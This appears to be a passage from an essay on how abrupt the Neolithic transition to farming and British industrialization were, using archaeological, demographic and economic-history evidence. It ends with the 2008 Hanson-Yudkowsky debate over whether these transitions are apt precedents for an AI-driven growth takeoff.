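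The remaining disagreement is about the figures since 1500. Christiano took their gradual acceleration as evidence against a sharp change. Garfinkel answered that a phase transition need not look like a switch from one steady growth rate to another, especially in world totals. New crops from the Americas raised the Old World's population during the same centuries. Because countries industrialized at different times, their combined output would accelerate gradually even if each country had changed abruptly.

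## How abrupt the turn to farming was

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe coined the phrase "Neolithic Revolution" in the 1930s for the transition to farming in the Neolithic, or New Stone Age. In a 1950 essay on the first cities, he explained that by "revolution" he meant the culmination of a gradual change in a community's economy and social life, not a sudden upheaval. That change could take thousands of years. It led to a rise in population that would appear as a bend in the graph if anyone had kept records.

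Applying his definition means checking how long the change took and whether population growth sped up when it came. World population totals are too sparse to settle either question, but archaeologists can follow the change in a single region, and southwest Asia has an unusually long and well-studied record.

### From gathering to farming in southwest Asia

| Stage | Rough dates | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
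| Intensive gathering of wild cereals | from about 21,000 BC | Wild grain in camps and early villages |
| Cultivation of wild plants | 9700–8700 BC, perhaps from 11,000 BC | Wild-type ears alongside large grains and possible field weeds |
| Domesticated cereals | first seen around 7500 BC, dominant between 7500 and 6300 BC | Ears that need threshing |
| Dependence on farming | after about 7500 BC, much later in many places | Domesticated crops as the main cereals |

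People gathered significant quantities of wild wheat, barley and oats about 23,000 years ago at Ohalo II, a camp on the Sea of Galilee. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* describes a later stage of the same practice, in which people cut some cereals with sickles, though sickles played only a minor part. They could also have plucked the ears by hand, uprooted whole plants or beaten the seed heads into containers. The method mattered a great deal later on because it determined which seeds people took home.

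Archaeologists distinguish wild cereals from domesticated ones by how the ear comes apart. A ripe wild ear shatters, meaning that the joints of its stem separate and the grains fall to the ground, where they can sprout. A domesticated ear stays whole until someone threshes it, because of mutations in two genes, *BTR1* and *BTR2*. A plant that cannot drop its grain does badly in the wild, but it does well if people harvest the ripe ears and sow the grain. Archaeologists can see the difference in charred fragments of ancient ears, because a joint that separated naturally has a smooth scar and one that broke in threshing has a rough scar.

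Tanno and Willcox (2006), in *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?*, used these scars to date the change. According to Science News' *Early farmers took time to tame wheat*, they examined 804 ear fragments from four ancient villages in southeastern Turkey and northern Syria. The oldest village, first settled about 10,200 years ago, had no domesticated wheat. A village about 9,250 years old had a little, and the two younger villages had progressively more. Tanno and Willcox concluded that non-shattering wheat emerged about 9,500 years ago and that shattering wheat was still common in cultivated fields about 2,000 years later.

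The more recent *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) covers the earlier part of the sequence. It compares Sharara and el-Hemmeh, two sites 25 km apart in southern Jordan. In the levels from before 8700 BC, none of the emmer (an early wheat) had domestic-type scars, and only a small proportion of the barley did. That small proportion is weak evidence of domestication, because about a tenth of the scars in modern wild barley are also rough, like domestic ones. When people lived at el-Hemmeh again, between 7500 and 7000 BC, most of the emmer and barley was domesticated. At least 1,200 years separate the two occupations, so el-Hemmeh alone cannot show whether the change took fifty years or a thousand. The evidence for a slow change comes from comparing many villages of different ages.

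Whitlam and colleagues also undermined a common argument for earlier domestication, that large grains at early sites show cultivation was already changing the plants. Barley grains at el-Hemmeh averaged 2.40 mm across when the ears were still wild and only 2.47 mm when they were domesticated. Carbon isotopes in the grains, which reflect how much water the plants had while the grain was forming, showed that larger grains at el-Hemmeh tended to grow in wetter conditions. Water accounted for about a quarter of the variation in size. Genes mattered as well, since the barley at Sharara grew in wetter conditions than the early barley at el-Hemmeh and still had smaller grains.

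The weeds mixed in with the cereals were also surprising, because most were kinds that grow in undisturbed soil. People at both sites were probably not tilling the ground every year, and may have done little more than keep grazing animals away and resow occasionally. If large grains do not prove that selection had begun, the secure evidence for genetic change starts later. The whole sequence is just as long, but for more of it people would have been tending plants that were still wild.

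Dependence on farming is harder to date. A non-shattering crop needs people to sow it, but the people who grow it can still get much of their food from the wild. Many populations combined a little farming with a lot of foraging for a very long time.

### Why domestication took longer than an experiment suggested

Many researchers once expected the change to be quick. In work published in 1990, Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies grew wild wheat in Cardiff and measured how strongly early methods of growing and harvesting would favour non-shattering plants. They put the measurements into a mathematical model of a primitive field. In the model, the non-shattering, domestic type took over in 20 to 30 years under the best conditions, and in only a few centuries with less favourable methods.

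The arithmetic behind such a result is simple. Suppose one plant in a million keeps its grain, and the harvesters gather all of its grain but only half of the grain of an ordinary plant, because the rest has already fallen. If they sow only what they gathered, the ratio of non-shattering to shattering plants doubles every year. Non-shattering plants then make up half the field after about twenty years. If the harvest favours them by only 1%, the same change takes about 1,400 years. And if they need 2,000 years to go from a tenth of the field to nine tenths, their average advantage is about 0.2% a year, which a farmer could never have noticed. (This sketch ignores crossing between plants, which is rare in wheat and barley.)

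The experiment and the archaeology are therefore compatible. Hillman and Davies showed how fast domestication could go if people used the right methods consistently, and the plant remains suggest that for a long time people did not. There are several possible reasons:

- People may have harvested the ears before they were ripe, when wild plants had not yet dropped their grain. An earlier study of el-Hemmeh found torn barley joints that suggest exactly this. Beating ripe ears into a basket would even have favoured the plants that shattered easily.
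- If people let a stand reseed itself in some years, the next crop came mostly from grain that had fallen.
- After a bad harvest, farmers may have collected fresh seed from wild stands, which would have undone years of selection.
- Wild and cultivated populations grew near each other, and selection differed from place to place. Allaby, Stevens and colleagues describe domestication as a process of thousands of plant generations, in which the strength of selection also changed over time. An annual cereal has one generation a year.

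Some researchers, including Shahal Abbo and Avi Gopher, reject the view that domestication was slow. Abbo and Gopher think people cultivated wild plants for a few decades, or a few centuries at most. *When half is more than the whole* warns against reading the proportions of shattering (wild) and non-shattering (domesticated) remains "simplistically". A village whose rubbish contains equal amounts of both was not necessarily halfway through a slow process. Its people could have grown fully domesticated wheat, gathered wild wheat from the hills and burned the waste in the same hearth. This objection weakens any estimate of speed based on a single site. It explains less well the long rise in the domestic share from older sites to younger ones, unless gathering also declined slowly, in which case the way people lived still changed gradually.

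Rye changed faster, though still over centuries rather than decades. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* identifies an episode in Europe in the first millennium BC when rye grains became 29% broader over 500 to 1,000 years, two to six times the rate for grain size in wheat and barley. By then Europeans had been farming for millennia, and rye grew as a weed in their fields before it became a crop, so it was exposed to established farming methods from the start. This fits the idea that human practice set the pace, although Whitlam's results are a reason not to assume that every increase in grain size is genetic.

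### Births, deaths and population growth

Population could have surged even if plants were domesticated slowly, so Childe's bend in the population graph is a separate question from the speed of domestication. Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel looked for the surge in prehistoric cemeteries, using the share of skeletons that belonged to children and adolescents. Where women have many children, young people make up more of the living and therefore more of the dead. He found that this share rose after farming arrived. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed the European cemeteries in the largest study of them up to then and confirmed the rise.

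Cemeteries give good evidence about births but poor evidence about population growth, which also depends on deaths. To estimate growth, archaeologists use radiocarbon dates. A larger population leaves more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so the number of dates from each century roughly indicates population size. Downey and colleagues found that the number of radiocarbon dates in Europe rose after farming arrived and correlated with the cemetery data.

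In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, however, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly found that foragers in Wyoming and Colorado between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago had about the same long-term population growth rate as European societies that were farming or turning to farming in the same era. They estimated the foragers' growth from 7,900 radiocarbon dates, correcting for the fact that older material is less likely to survive. The population grew by about 0.041% a year, doubling every 1,700 years. The anthropologist Robert Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, considered the method sound and the comparison compelling.

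Some researchers have estimated that the turn to farming added about two births per woman. Populations grew far more slowly than those births alone would imply, so deaths must have risen to match them fairly soon. Zahid and colleagues calculated that, at the death rates of modern foragers, a population needs 4.11 births per woman to grow by 0.04% a year and 4.15 to grow twice as fast. On the same assumptions, two extra births with no extra deaths would mean growth of roughly 1.5% a year. A population would then double in under fifty years, and a village of a thousand would pass a billion people within a millennium.

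Some regional records appear to show population surging, then slowing or falling. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 radiocarbon dates from the central Mediterranean, which show growth starting about 8,100 years ago, peaking 600 years later and then declining for about a thousand years. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds a considerable shift in the growth rate on the Japanese island of Kyushu about a century after rice farming began there. Radiocarbon dates from Britain and Ireland also jump around 4000 BC, when cereal farming arrived. Settled farmers may leave more datable material per person than mobile foragers, which would exaggerate all these surges. The surges are still the best candidates for sudden growth in the record, but they were local. Forager populations also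 fluctuated, and in Wyoming and Colorado their growth or decline averaged over a century could be more than ten times as fast as the long-term rate.

In eastern North America, population growth seems to have come before farming. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports that Codding and Weitzel, using more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates, found that the population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago. People there domesticated plants about 5,000 years ago, so farming looks more like a response to crowding than the cause of faster growth.

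There are reasons for caution about the forager result. Zahid and colleagues measured growth only for the period when it was clearly exponential. After that, the Wyoming and Colorado record levels off and then declines, possibly because people moved away, although the record for North America as a whole does not show this decline. The rate is also an average over thousands of years. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* addresses a question that researchers are still working on.

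If the result holds even roughly, the step from late foraging to farming looks like a factor of about two, instead of the factor of about 250 that Hanson attributed to farming. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado doubled every 1,700 years, and his farming economy doubled every 900. Growth must still have sped up at some point. Projecting the billion people alive in 1800 back 50,000 years at 0.04% a year leaves only a handful, and the real population, though small, was well above that. But the speed-up may have come with the spread of modern humans across the world, or with the warmer and steadier climate that began about 12,000 years ago. Zahid and colleagues favoured climate or something in human biology as the regulator of long-term growth, and they cited genetic work in which population expansion began before farming. Hanson's later dating, with growth accelerating from about 100,000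 years ago, also puts much of the change before farming.

### Whether early farming was more productive

The economist Samuel Bowles tested the idea that people took up farming, like the steam engine, because it let them produce more for the same work. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, he used data on recent foragers and on farmers who had only hand tools to calculate how many kilocalories each obtained per hour of labour. He counted the hours spent husking and grinding grain, and allowed for grain lost in storage or kept as seed.

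Farming yielded about 1,041 kilocalories an hour, or 63% of the roughly 1,662 that foraging yielded. The ratio falls to 58 or 59% after allowing for the wait between planting and eating and for the risk of relying on a few crops.

The data come from modern people, which could bias the result in either direction. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops improved by thousands of years of selection, while recent foragers live mostly on land that farmers did not want. Both facts should make farming look better than it was at the start. However, some of the farmers in his data were short of land, which would make farming look worse, so he raised all the farming figures by 8% to compensate. The sample of foraging economies is small and varies widely, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but the first farmers still seem unlikely to have been far ahead of foragers.

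Bowles argued that a little farming can be worthwhile even if farming is worse than foraging on average, because a forager who gives a few hours to a garden gives up only the least rewarding foraging. This explains small gardens but not full dependence on farming, because the last hours of foraging a family gives up are the most rewarding. He suggested social causes for the later spread. Farmers moved around less, which made raising children easier. They also lived more densely and had stores worth defending, which may have made them stronger in war. *Spread of the cycles* adds that foraging brings diminishing returns as an area fills up, whereas farmers with plenty of spare land get roughly constant returns. Above some population density, farming becomes worthwhile, and if the population falls again people can go back to foraging, as some have done.

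At first, farming probably produced more food per hectare with little or no gain per hour of work. Growth came from the larger population an area could support, and populations take generations to reach that limit. Farming also began independently at least six to ten times after the last Ice Age, which would be unlikely if it had depended on a single brilliant discovery.

### Fast replacement and slow spread

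Once a complete farming way of life existed, it could take over a district quite quickly. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, estimated how quickly for eastern Iberia, Denmark and Kyushu. They adapted equations that ecologists use for competing species. In the model, the number of foragers *H* changes each year by

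*g* × *H* × (1 − *H*/*K*) − *d* × *H* × *F*

where *g* is their growth rate, *K* is the largest number the land can support, *F* is the number of farmers and *d* measures how many foragers each encounter removes. They may die, move away or become farmers. A similar equation describes the farmers, with extra terms for migrants and for foragers who join them. The team ran the model many thousands of times and kept the runs that best matched the radiocarbon dates.

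| Region | Years until farmers outnumbered foragers | Years until foragers disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 | 341 |
| Kyushu | 417 | 523 |
| Denmark | 458 | 735 |

These are averages over the retained runs, and the samples are small, with 69 dates for Iberia, 58 for Kyushu and 102 for Denmark. The team considered only cases in which the farmers eventually prevail, so the model cannot show that their success was inevitable. In more than half of the retained Danish runs, a noticeable number of foragers remained when the study period ended. Farmers took about seven generations to become the majority in Iberia and about eighteen in Denmark.

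Migration explains part of the speed. Ancient DNA studies that Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues cite indicate that farming expanded rapidly in southern Scandinavia after about 4000 BC because farmers moved in, so local foragers did not have to learn to farm first. On Kyushu, the prevailing view is that farmers arrived from the Korean peninsula in several waves and had children with the people already there. In both places the newcomers brought crops that other people had spent thousands of years domesticating.

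Between such episodes the frontier moved slowly or stood still. Domesticated cereals were widespread in southwest Asia by about 7000 BC. Farming reached eastern Iberia around 5600 BC, and Britain and Denmark around 4000 BC. It spread the roughly 3,700 km from Jordan to Britain at an average of about a kilometre a year, the figure archaeologists usually give for Europe as a whole. But the pace was uneven. The frontier stopped just south of Denmark around 5200 BC, stayed there for over a millennium, and then moved rapidly as far as central Sweden.

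A standard explanation of the average speed is the wave of advance, in which farming families multiply and some of their children settle a little further on. In its simplest form the front moves at

speed = 2 × √(*a* × *D*)

where *a* is the growth rate of the pioneers and *D* measures how far people move from their birthplace. If *a* is 2% a year and *D* is 15 square kilometres a year, the front advances about 1.1 km a year. Because of the square root, pioneers who multiply four times as fast push the front only twice as fast. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* applies a model of this type to Scandinavia. It takes the growth rate from radiocarbon dates at Neolithic sites, because the usual rates come from farmers at lower latitudes, where people tend to have more children.

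The argument from history to AI concerns how quickly a new growth mode first appears, so the relevant case is the slow development of farming in southwest Asia. Its slow spread matters too, because world growth changes only when farming covers a good part of the world. About 3,400 years passed between the first well-attested cultivation, around 9700 BC, and the time when non-shattering cereals dominated everywhere in the Fertile Crescent, by about 6300 BC. Farming took another 2,300 years to reach Denmark. People in Iberia and Denmark who lost their hunting grounds within a few generations could reasonably call the change abrupt, but the farming that reached them had already been developed elsewhere.

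By Hanson's measure, even the full 5,700 years farming took to reach Denmark is only 2.3% of a foraging-era doubling. But foragers living at the same time had a doubling time of 1,700 years. At that rate, the change in southwest Asia took two full doublings and the spread to Denmark brings the total to more than three, so the turn to farming was not abrupt even in relative terms. It is abrupt only relative to a foraging growth rate averaged over two million years, nine tenths of which had passed before anatomically modern humans existed.

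## How abrupt British industrialization was

Historians can follow British industrialization almost decade by decade through wage records, parish registers, customs ledgers and patents, whereas the evidence for early farming is mostly charred grain, bones and radiocarbon dates. They still disagree about how abrupt industrialization was, largely because they measure different things.

### The take-off and its revision

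For much of the twentieth century, British industrialization was usually seen as a sharp break in the late eighteenth century. The economic historian Walt Rostow gave this view its best-known form in 1960. In his account, a country that has met certain preconditions roughly doubles the share of income it invests, and within two or three decades it "takes off" into self-sustaining growth. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802. AI takeoff uses the same metaphor, but Rostow meant the start of steady growth, not a change in who or what runs the world. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who made the first national accounts for the period, thought growth began slowly and unevenly. But in their figures, output grew by about 3% a year in the early nineteenth century and industrial output by about 4%, both faster than ever before.

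In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British industrial growth. In *British Industrialization Before 1841*, Harley compiled new indices showing that industry grew about a third more slowly than previously estimated. He concluded that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century must have been nearly twice the previous estimate. Economists know the later level of output better and work backwards from it, so a slower growth rate implies a higher starting level. Over seventy years, growth of 3% a year multiplies output by about eight and growth of 2% by about four, so the slower rate implies a starting level twice as high. More of Britain's industry must therefore have developed before 1750 than people had thought.

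*Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) compares Crafts's revised productivity figures for the whole economy with earlier ones by Charles Feinstein. Productivity growth here means growth in total factor productivity, the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of extra workers and capital.

| Estimate | Period | Output growth per year | Doubling time at that rate | Productivity growth per year |
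|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 1761–1800 | 1.1% | 63 years | 0.2% |
| Feinstein | 1801–30 | 2.7% | 26 years | 1.3% |
| Feinstein | 1831–60 | 2.5% | 28 years | 0.8% |
| Crafts | 1760–80 | 0.6% | 116 years | 0.0% |
| Crafts | 1780–1831 | 1.7% | 41 years | 0.3% |
| Crafts | 1831–73 | 2.4% | 29 years | 0.75% |

Feinstein's figures look like a take-off. Growth and productivity both jump around 1800, and growth then levels off. In Crafts's figures, output growth rises in two steps, and productivity growth stays low until the 1830s.

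Growth still accelerated in the revised figures. The growth rate nearly tripled between Crafts's first two periods, proportionally as large an increase as in Feinstein's figures. But much of that increase came from more people working. Subtracting the labour force growth implied by Crafts's figures leaves output per worker hardly growing in 1760–80, growing by about 0.4% a year from then until 1831, and growing by more than 1% a year only after that.

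### Fast industries in a slow total

How could the total grow so slowly in the age of the spinning mule and the steam engine? A national growth rate is an average of the growth rates of all industries, with each one weighted by its share of output. Suppose that one industry makes up 2% of the economy and grows by 8% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. The total then grows by

0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.14%

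which is barely more than if the fast industry did not exist. After 25 years at the same rates, the fast industry makes up about 10% of output and the total grows by 1.7% a year. After 50 years the share is 37% and the total grows by 3.6%. The total has accelerated for half a century although neither part of the economy has changed its pace.

The same example shows how an index can exaggerate early growth. A statistician who gave the fast industry its final weight of 37% in every year would find growth of 3.6% from the first year. Harley made this kind of criticism of the older index of industrial production, which he thought gave cotton too much weight.

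Steam is the best real example. Crafts estimates that railway capital grew by about 16% a year between 1830 and 1860, but it earned only 0.9% of national income, so it added just 0.15 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. Railways and stationary steam engines together added 0.24 points a year in those decades, while steam added less than 0.01 before 1830. Crafts also cites Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without James Watt's improved engine of 1769. Water power remained cheaper than steam for most of the textile industry until the 1830s, and the famous textile inventions were designed for other sources of power and only later ran on steam.

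The six sectors that modernized first (cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways) still did most of the work. Between 1780 and 1860 they contributed 0.46 of the 0.78 points by which output per worker grew each year, although their capital earned only about 6% of national income. Their capital stock shows how uneven the change was:

| Industry | Capital in 1780 (£ million, 1850s prices) | Capital in 1860 | Average doubling time |
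|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.1 | 44 | 15 years |
| Cotton | 1.9 | 46 | 17 years |
| Wool | 7.4 | 13 | 98 years |

Iron and cotton were already expanding at roughly the pace Hanson gives for the whole industrial era, while wool was growing at a pace that was ordinary in 1700. Steam power grew as steadily as iron. Britain had about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800, 160,000 in 1830, 1.7 million in 1870 and 9.65 million in 1907, so the total doubled every 12 to 15 years for over a century. The early figures are incomplete, but they show no single leap.

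### What wages and population reveal about productivity

National accounts for this period either begin in the 1700s at the earliest or rely on patchy evidence for the years before, so they can't easily show what growth was like before industrialization. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) instead estimates growth back to 1250 from two of the best-recorded series for England, real wages and population.

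Their starting point is that land is fixed. When more people work the same land, each extra worker adds less, so wages fall. If productivity doesn't change, wages and population should therefore move up and down along a single curve. In logarithms, the simplest version is

wage = constant + productivity − *α* × labour

where *α* measures how sharply wages fall as the workforce grows. Anyone who knows *α* can work out productivity from the other two series. To estimate *α*, Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death of 1348, which changed the population for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages down. The result was 0.70, which means that a workforce 10% smaller raises wages by about 7%.

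Before 1600, the data on English real wages and population fit a single curve well. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until in the 1630s both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which means productivity had barely changed in more than three centuries. After that, the data move off the curve, as population and wages rose together.

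Their best estimate is that productivity growth was zero before 1600. It could have been slightly above zero, since a rate of 0.4% per decade, which one can derive from Kremer's world population figures, also lies within their margin of error. From 1600 to 1800 productivity grew by about 2% per decade, and from 1810 to 1860 by about 5%. Those are the figures from their preferred model. Their simpler models give a much sharper break:

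| Model | Growth per decade, 1600 to about 1800 | Growth per decade after 1810 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% | about 5 times |
| With capital added | 3% | 16% | about 5 times |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 2% | 5% | 2.5 times |

The models differ in how they explain real wages after 1760. England's population grew explosively, which should have pushed wages down sharply given the earlier relationship between population and wages, yet wages eventually rose. If land stays as important to production as before, only a surge in productivity can explain this. The preferred model lets the importance of land change. Because land rents rose only modestly while labour and capital grew very fast, it estimates that land's importance roughly halved by 1860. Population growth therefore lowered wages less, so a smaller rise in productivity is enough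 to explain why they rose.

The reason is coal. Before steam power, most energy came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which need land for fodder, food or forest. Coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700, and over nine tenths in 1850. Bouscasse and colleagues say that whether to count this shift as productivity growth or as structural change in the economy depends on how detailed a model one wants. So the size of the break around 1800 depends partly on how productivity growth is defined, and people who quote the 5% figure as proof that little happened leave out the biggest change in the model.

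The dates are less certain than they look. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the first break but fixed the second in 1810 by assumption. In the simplest model, there is a 59% chance that the first break came before 1640 and a 73% chance that it came before 1680, though the fuller models give stronger support for 1600. In the preferred model, the plausible range for growth after 1810 (3% to 8% per decade) overlaps slightly with the range for the two centuries before it (1% to 4%). The method assumes that wages reflect what a worker adds to output, and it counts as productivity anything the model leaves out, including better institutions, trade and colonial exploitation.

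Other researchers' estimates are quite different. In the best-known earlier productivity series, Gregory Clark estimated that England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, a result partly due to an error he later corrected. Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors estimated that British output per person had been growing slowly since about 1270. But if Bouscasse and colleagues are right, sustained growth began well over a century before the first factories.

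### What national totals can miss

Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, argued that economists had failed to find a revolution because they looked at the wrong evidence. People at the time saw one easily. In 1806 Patrick Colquhoun wrote that manufactures had progressed over the previous thirty years with a rapidity that "exceeds all credibility".

Some of Berg and Hudson's objections concern the data. Crafts relied on tables of how many people worked in each sector, and these could be off by up to 60% even for groups as large as industry or agriculture. The tables were based mostly on burial records, which rarely list the occupations of women and children, a growing part of the manufacturing workforce. His sample of industries also left out food processing, metal wares, chemicals and engineering. Berg and Hudson inferred that his totals probably understate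 growth. That is possible, but missing data can also make growth look faster than it was. If small workshops left few records and factories left many, some of the recorded growth was only work moving from workshops to factories.

The regional evidence for abrupt change is stronger. British output of wool textiles rose by 150% over the eighteenth century, which seems modest, but Yorkshire's share of it rose from about 20% to about 60%. If national output started at 100, Yorkshire's rose from 20 to 150, more than sevenfold, while the rest of the country's rose from 80 to 100. The national figure alone doesn't show that one region reorganized a whole industry while others stagnated. Even so, a sevenfold rise in a century is about 2% a year, so the change in Yorkshire was drastic but not quick.

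Berg and Hudson also rejected the division between a small modern sector and a large traditional one, on which the idea of "fast industries in a slow total" rests. Cotton masters spun yarn in steam-powered factories and sent it out to weavers working by hand at home. Woollen artisans in West Yorkshire jointly built mills for some of the processes. If the two sectors depended on each other this closely, we can't measure the effect of the new technology from the factories alone. Crafts's figures for steam also leave out any gains that steam made possible elsewhere in the economy, though he thought these were small before 1860.

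A further objection is that productivity could stagnate during the years when the economy was changing most, because new machines broke down and soon became obsolete, and workers needed time to learn new skills. Berg and Hudson cite evidence that productivity growth in England followed the rise in patents by about 40 years. Crafts accepts a version of this, since he found that steam took a long time to raise productivity, while electricity and computers took less. A slow response in the output figures is therefore compatible with a burst of invention, but it does not prove that there was one, and patent counts do not measure how much each invention mattered.

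Temin's *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* used trade data to test whether technical change was confined to a few industries, a view he attributed to Crafts and Harley, or ran through the whole economy, as the historians T. S. Ashton and David Landes held. In the theory of trade that Temin used, a country exports the goods it makes relatively efficiently, so if only cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have ended up importing most other manufactures. Instead it went on exporting many of them, which he took as support for the broader view. Crafts and Harley replied that a fast-growing population had to import food and pay for it with exports of many kinds, so the pattern of trade could also fit their view. Voth, in *The Longest Years*, thought their reply suggested that they might have to modify their earlier emphasis on agriculture's contribution. Improvement outside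 cotton and iron may have been wider than the first revised figures implied, but the exchange is weak evidence of how quickly it came.

### Slow growth and a change of regime

Whether industrialization was sudden depends on which of these measures one uses. By Crafts's estimates, total output grew four times as fast in 1831–73 as in 1760–80. At the earlier rate, output would have taken 116 years to double, which is longer than the whole period from 1780 to 1873. The acceleration was therefore sudden by the relative measure that Hanson used.

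The productivity data lead to almost the opposite conclusion, because productivity grew slowly for two centuries before it sped up. Hanson's measure doesn't work well here either. It depends on the growth rate before 1600, and the data can't distinguish no growth from growth of 0.4% per decade, so we can't say how sudden the change was by this measure. With no growth, the old doubling time would be infinite, and a transition of any length would count as sudden. At 0.4% per decade, the doubling time would be about 1,700 years, and the two centuries from 1600 to 1800 would take up 12% of it.

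The growth of individual industries comes closest to what people usually mean by a revolution. A mill town could be transformed within a working life. But iron, cotton and steam power reached their 1860 size by doubling many times at a fairly steady pace, so anyone who had tracked them from 1780 could have predicted their growth.

The remaining question is whether England moved from an economy that could not keep growing to one that could. There the case for a real break is strong, even though it happened slowly. England was not the first place to grow for a century or more. Song China and the Dutch Republic both did, and in a world limited by land such growth tended to stop. In the model that Bouscasse and colleagues use, rising wages make the population grow, which pushes wages back down until they settle at a ceiling. The logarithm of that ceiling is

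productivity growth / (*α* × *γ*) + constant

where *γ* measures how strongly the population responds to income. On their preferred estimates, growth of 2% per decade from 1600 put the ceiling at about three and a half times the wage of an economy that does not grow. By 1860, with faster growth and land mattering half as much, it was several hundred times that wage, which in practice is no ceiling at all. The exact numbers deserve little trust, because *γ* is so small that it could be zero, but both changes push in the same direction. Crafts describes the same break from the other side. The British economy absorbed population growth that in earlier centuries would have lowered output per worker, and he still thought this made the industrial revolution a historical discontinuity.

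Industrialization could start slowly and still be a real change in how the economy grew, but this makes the precedent harder to use as a warning. In 1700 England had been growing for about a century, as other countries had before it, and nothing in its growth rate showed that this time growth would last. The better clue was that coal already supplied half of England's energy, so the supply of land had begun to constrain growth less long before anyone built a factory.

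## The 2008 debate over farming and industry as precedents

Even if historians agreed on how Britain industrialized, we would still not know whether its industrialization is a good precedent for AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, briefly in June and at much greater length in November.

### Four events in one class

In his June post, *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson listed four times a much faster growth mode had appeared: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He used the timing and size of these transitions to estimate the next one, without needing them to share a cause. He expected people with inside knowledge to argue that the next transition would be an exception, and he compared them to those who had explained why the old rules did not apply to the dot-com economy.

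His warning draws on experiments about planning. Yudkowsky described one in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, a later reply to the June post. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked, they said they had also finished similar tasks one day before the deadline, so they would have predicted better from their record than from their plans. Yudkowsky accepted the result but denied that it carried over to AI. He argued that someone forecasting homework has many past cases that resemble one another as closely as they resemble the new one, so the forecast is like drawing one more ball from the same barrel. Hanson had four cases, ranging from the brains of early animals to factories, and nobody had shown that people forecast such things better when they rely on statistics alone.

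Hanson answered in the comments that it was unfair to say he wanted to stop the discussion. He had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, he said, and his replies had gone well beyond this one projection. He thought inside and outside views differed only by degree, and that forecasts should be judged by which abstractions they relied on and how well grounded those were. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually kept arguing, but still thought the June post had treated further argument as suspect.

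### Whether the grouping contains the conclusion

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson used "abstraction" to mean a description that keeps some features of a thing and neglects the rest. To work out how hard a hammer hits, for example, we need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in the recoil. To decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, we need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. Comparing a hammer to a mask because they have similar colours is useless for estimating how hard it is to carry, but sensible for choosing something to hang on a wall. On this view, no feature is deep or superficial in itself, and an abstraction should be judged by whether it suits the purpose. Hanson claimed that the abstractions economists use to study innovation and growth were suited to thinking about the arrival of machine minds, and that in those terms the arrivals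 of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to it.

Yudkowsky replied the next day, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, that Hanson had almost completed his argument by using the same word for self-improving AI and for these earlier events. He distinguished two ways of drawing a boundary around a set of things. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because we know that a chemical in it disrupts the junctions between nerves and muscles. The second prediction would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. He thought that causal knowledge of this kind decides which similarities matter. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass, but a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and would still be hard to fit into a tool kit.

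Hanson answered that his categories were not arbitrary. In Yudkowsky's own scenario, the overall capability of a largely autonomous system suddenly grows faster because more of its output feeds back into growth, and thousands of economists had spent decades testing ideas about such systems. This is a good defence of using growth economics but a weaker defence of the categories, because growth economists had not tested Hanson's own idea that animal brains and factories belong in one class.

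Yudkowsky's complaint also has force because Hanson chose only events after which growth sped up greatly. Such a list can give us some idea of how large the next speed-up might be, if there is one. We can't use it to predict whether a particular invention will cause a speed-up, since it leaves out all the inventions that didn't, or whether an invention that works in a new way would produce a speed-up of the usual size.

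Hanson later offered a base rate in *Foom Debate, Again*. He wrote that many dozens of factors had affected growth over the last few million years, but growth had greatly and lastingly sped up only three times. If there were fifty such factors, for instance, a new one would have about a 6% chance of starting a new growth mode. He called the precedents "a useful if weak data-driven prior" and denied that he had ever believed in one true analogy. But this base rate applies to AI only if AI is a typical new factor. Hanson allowed that a good theory of growth might identify one factor as unusually likely to matter, and Yudkowsky claimed to have such a theory.

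### The comparison with the dawn of life

Yudkowsky said in a comment that he wouldn't begin to compare self-improving AI to anything except the dawn of life. He meant the comparison only to show how large the event would be, since he did not think anyone could extrapolate from one to the other.

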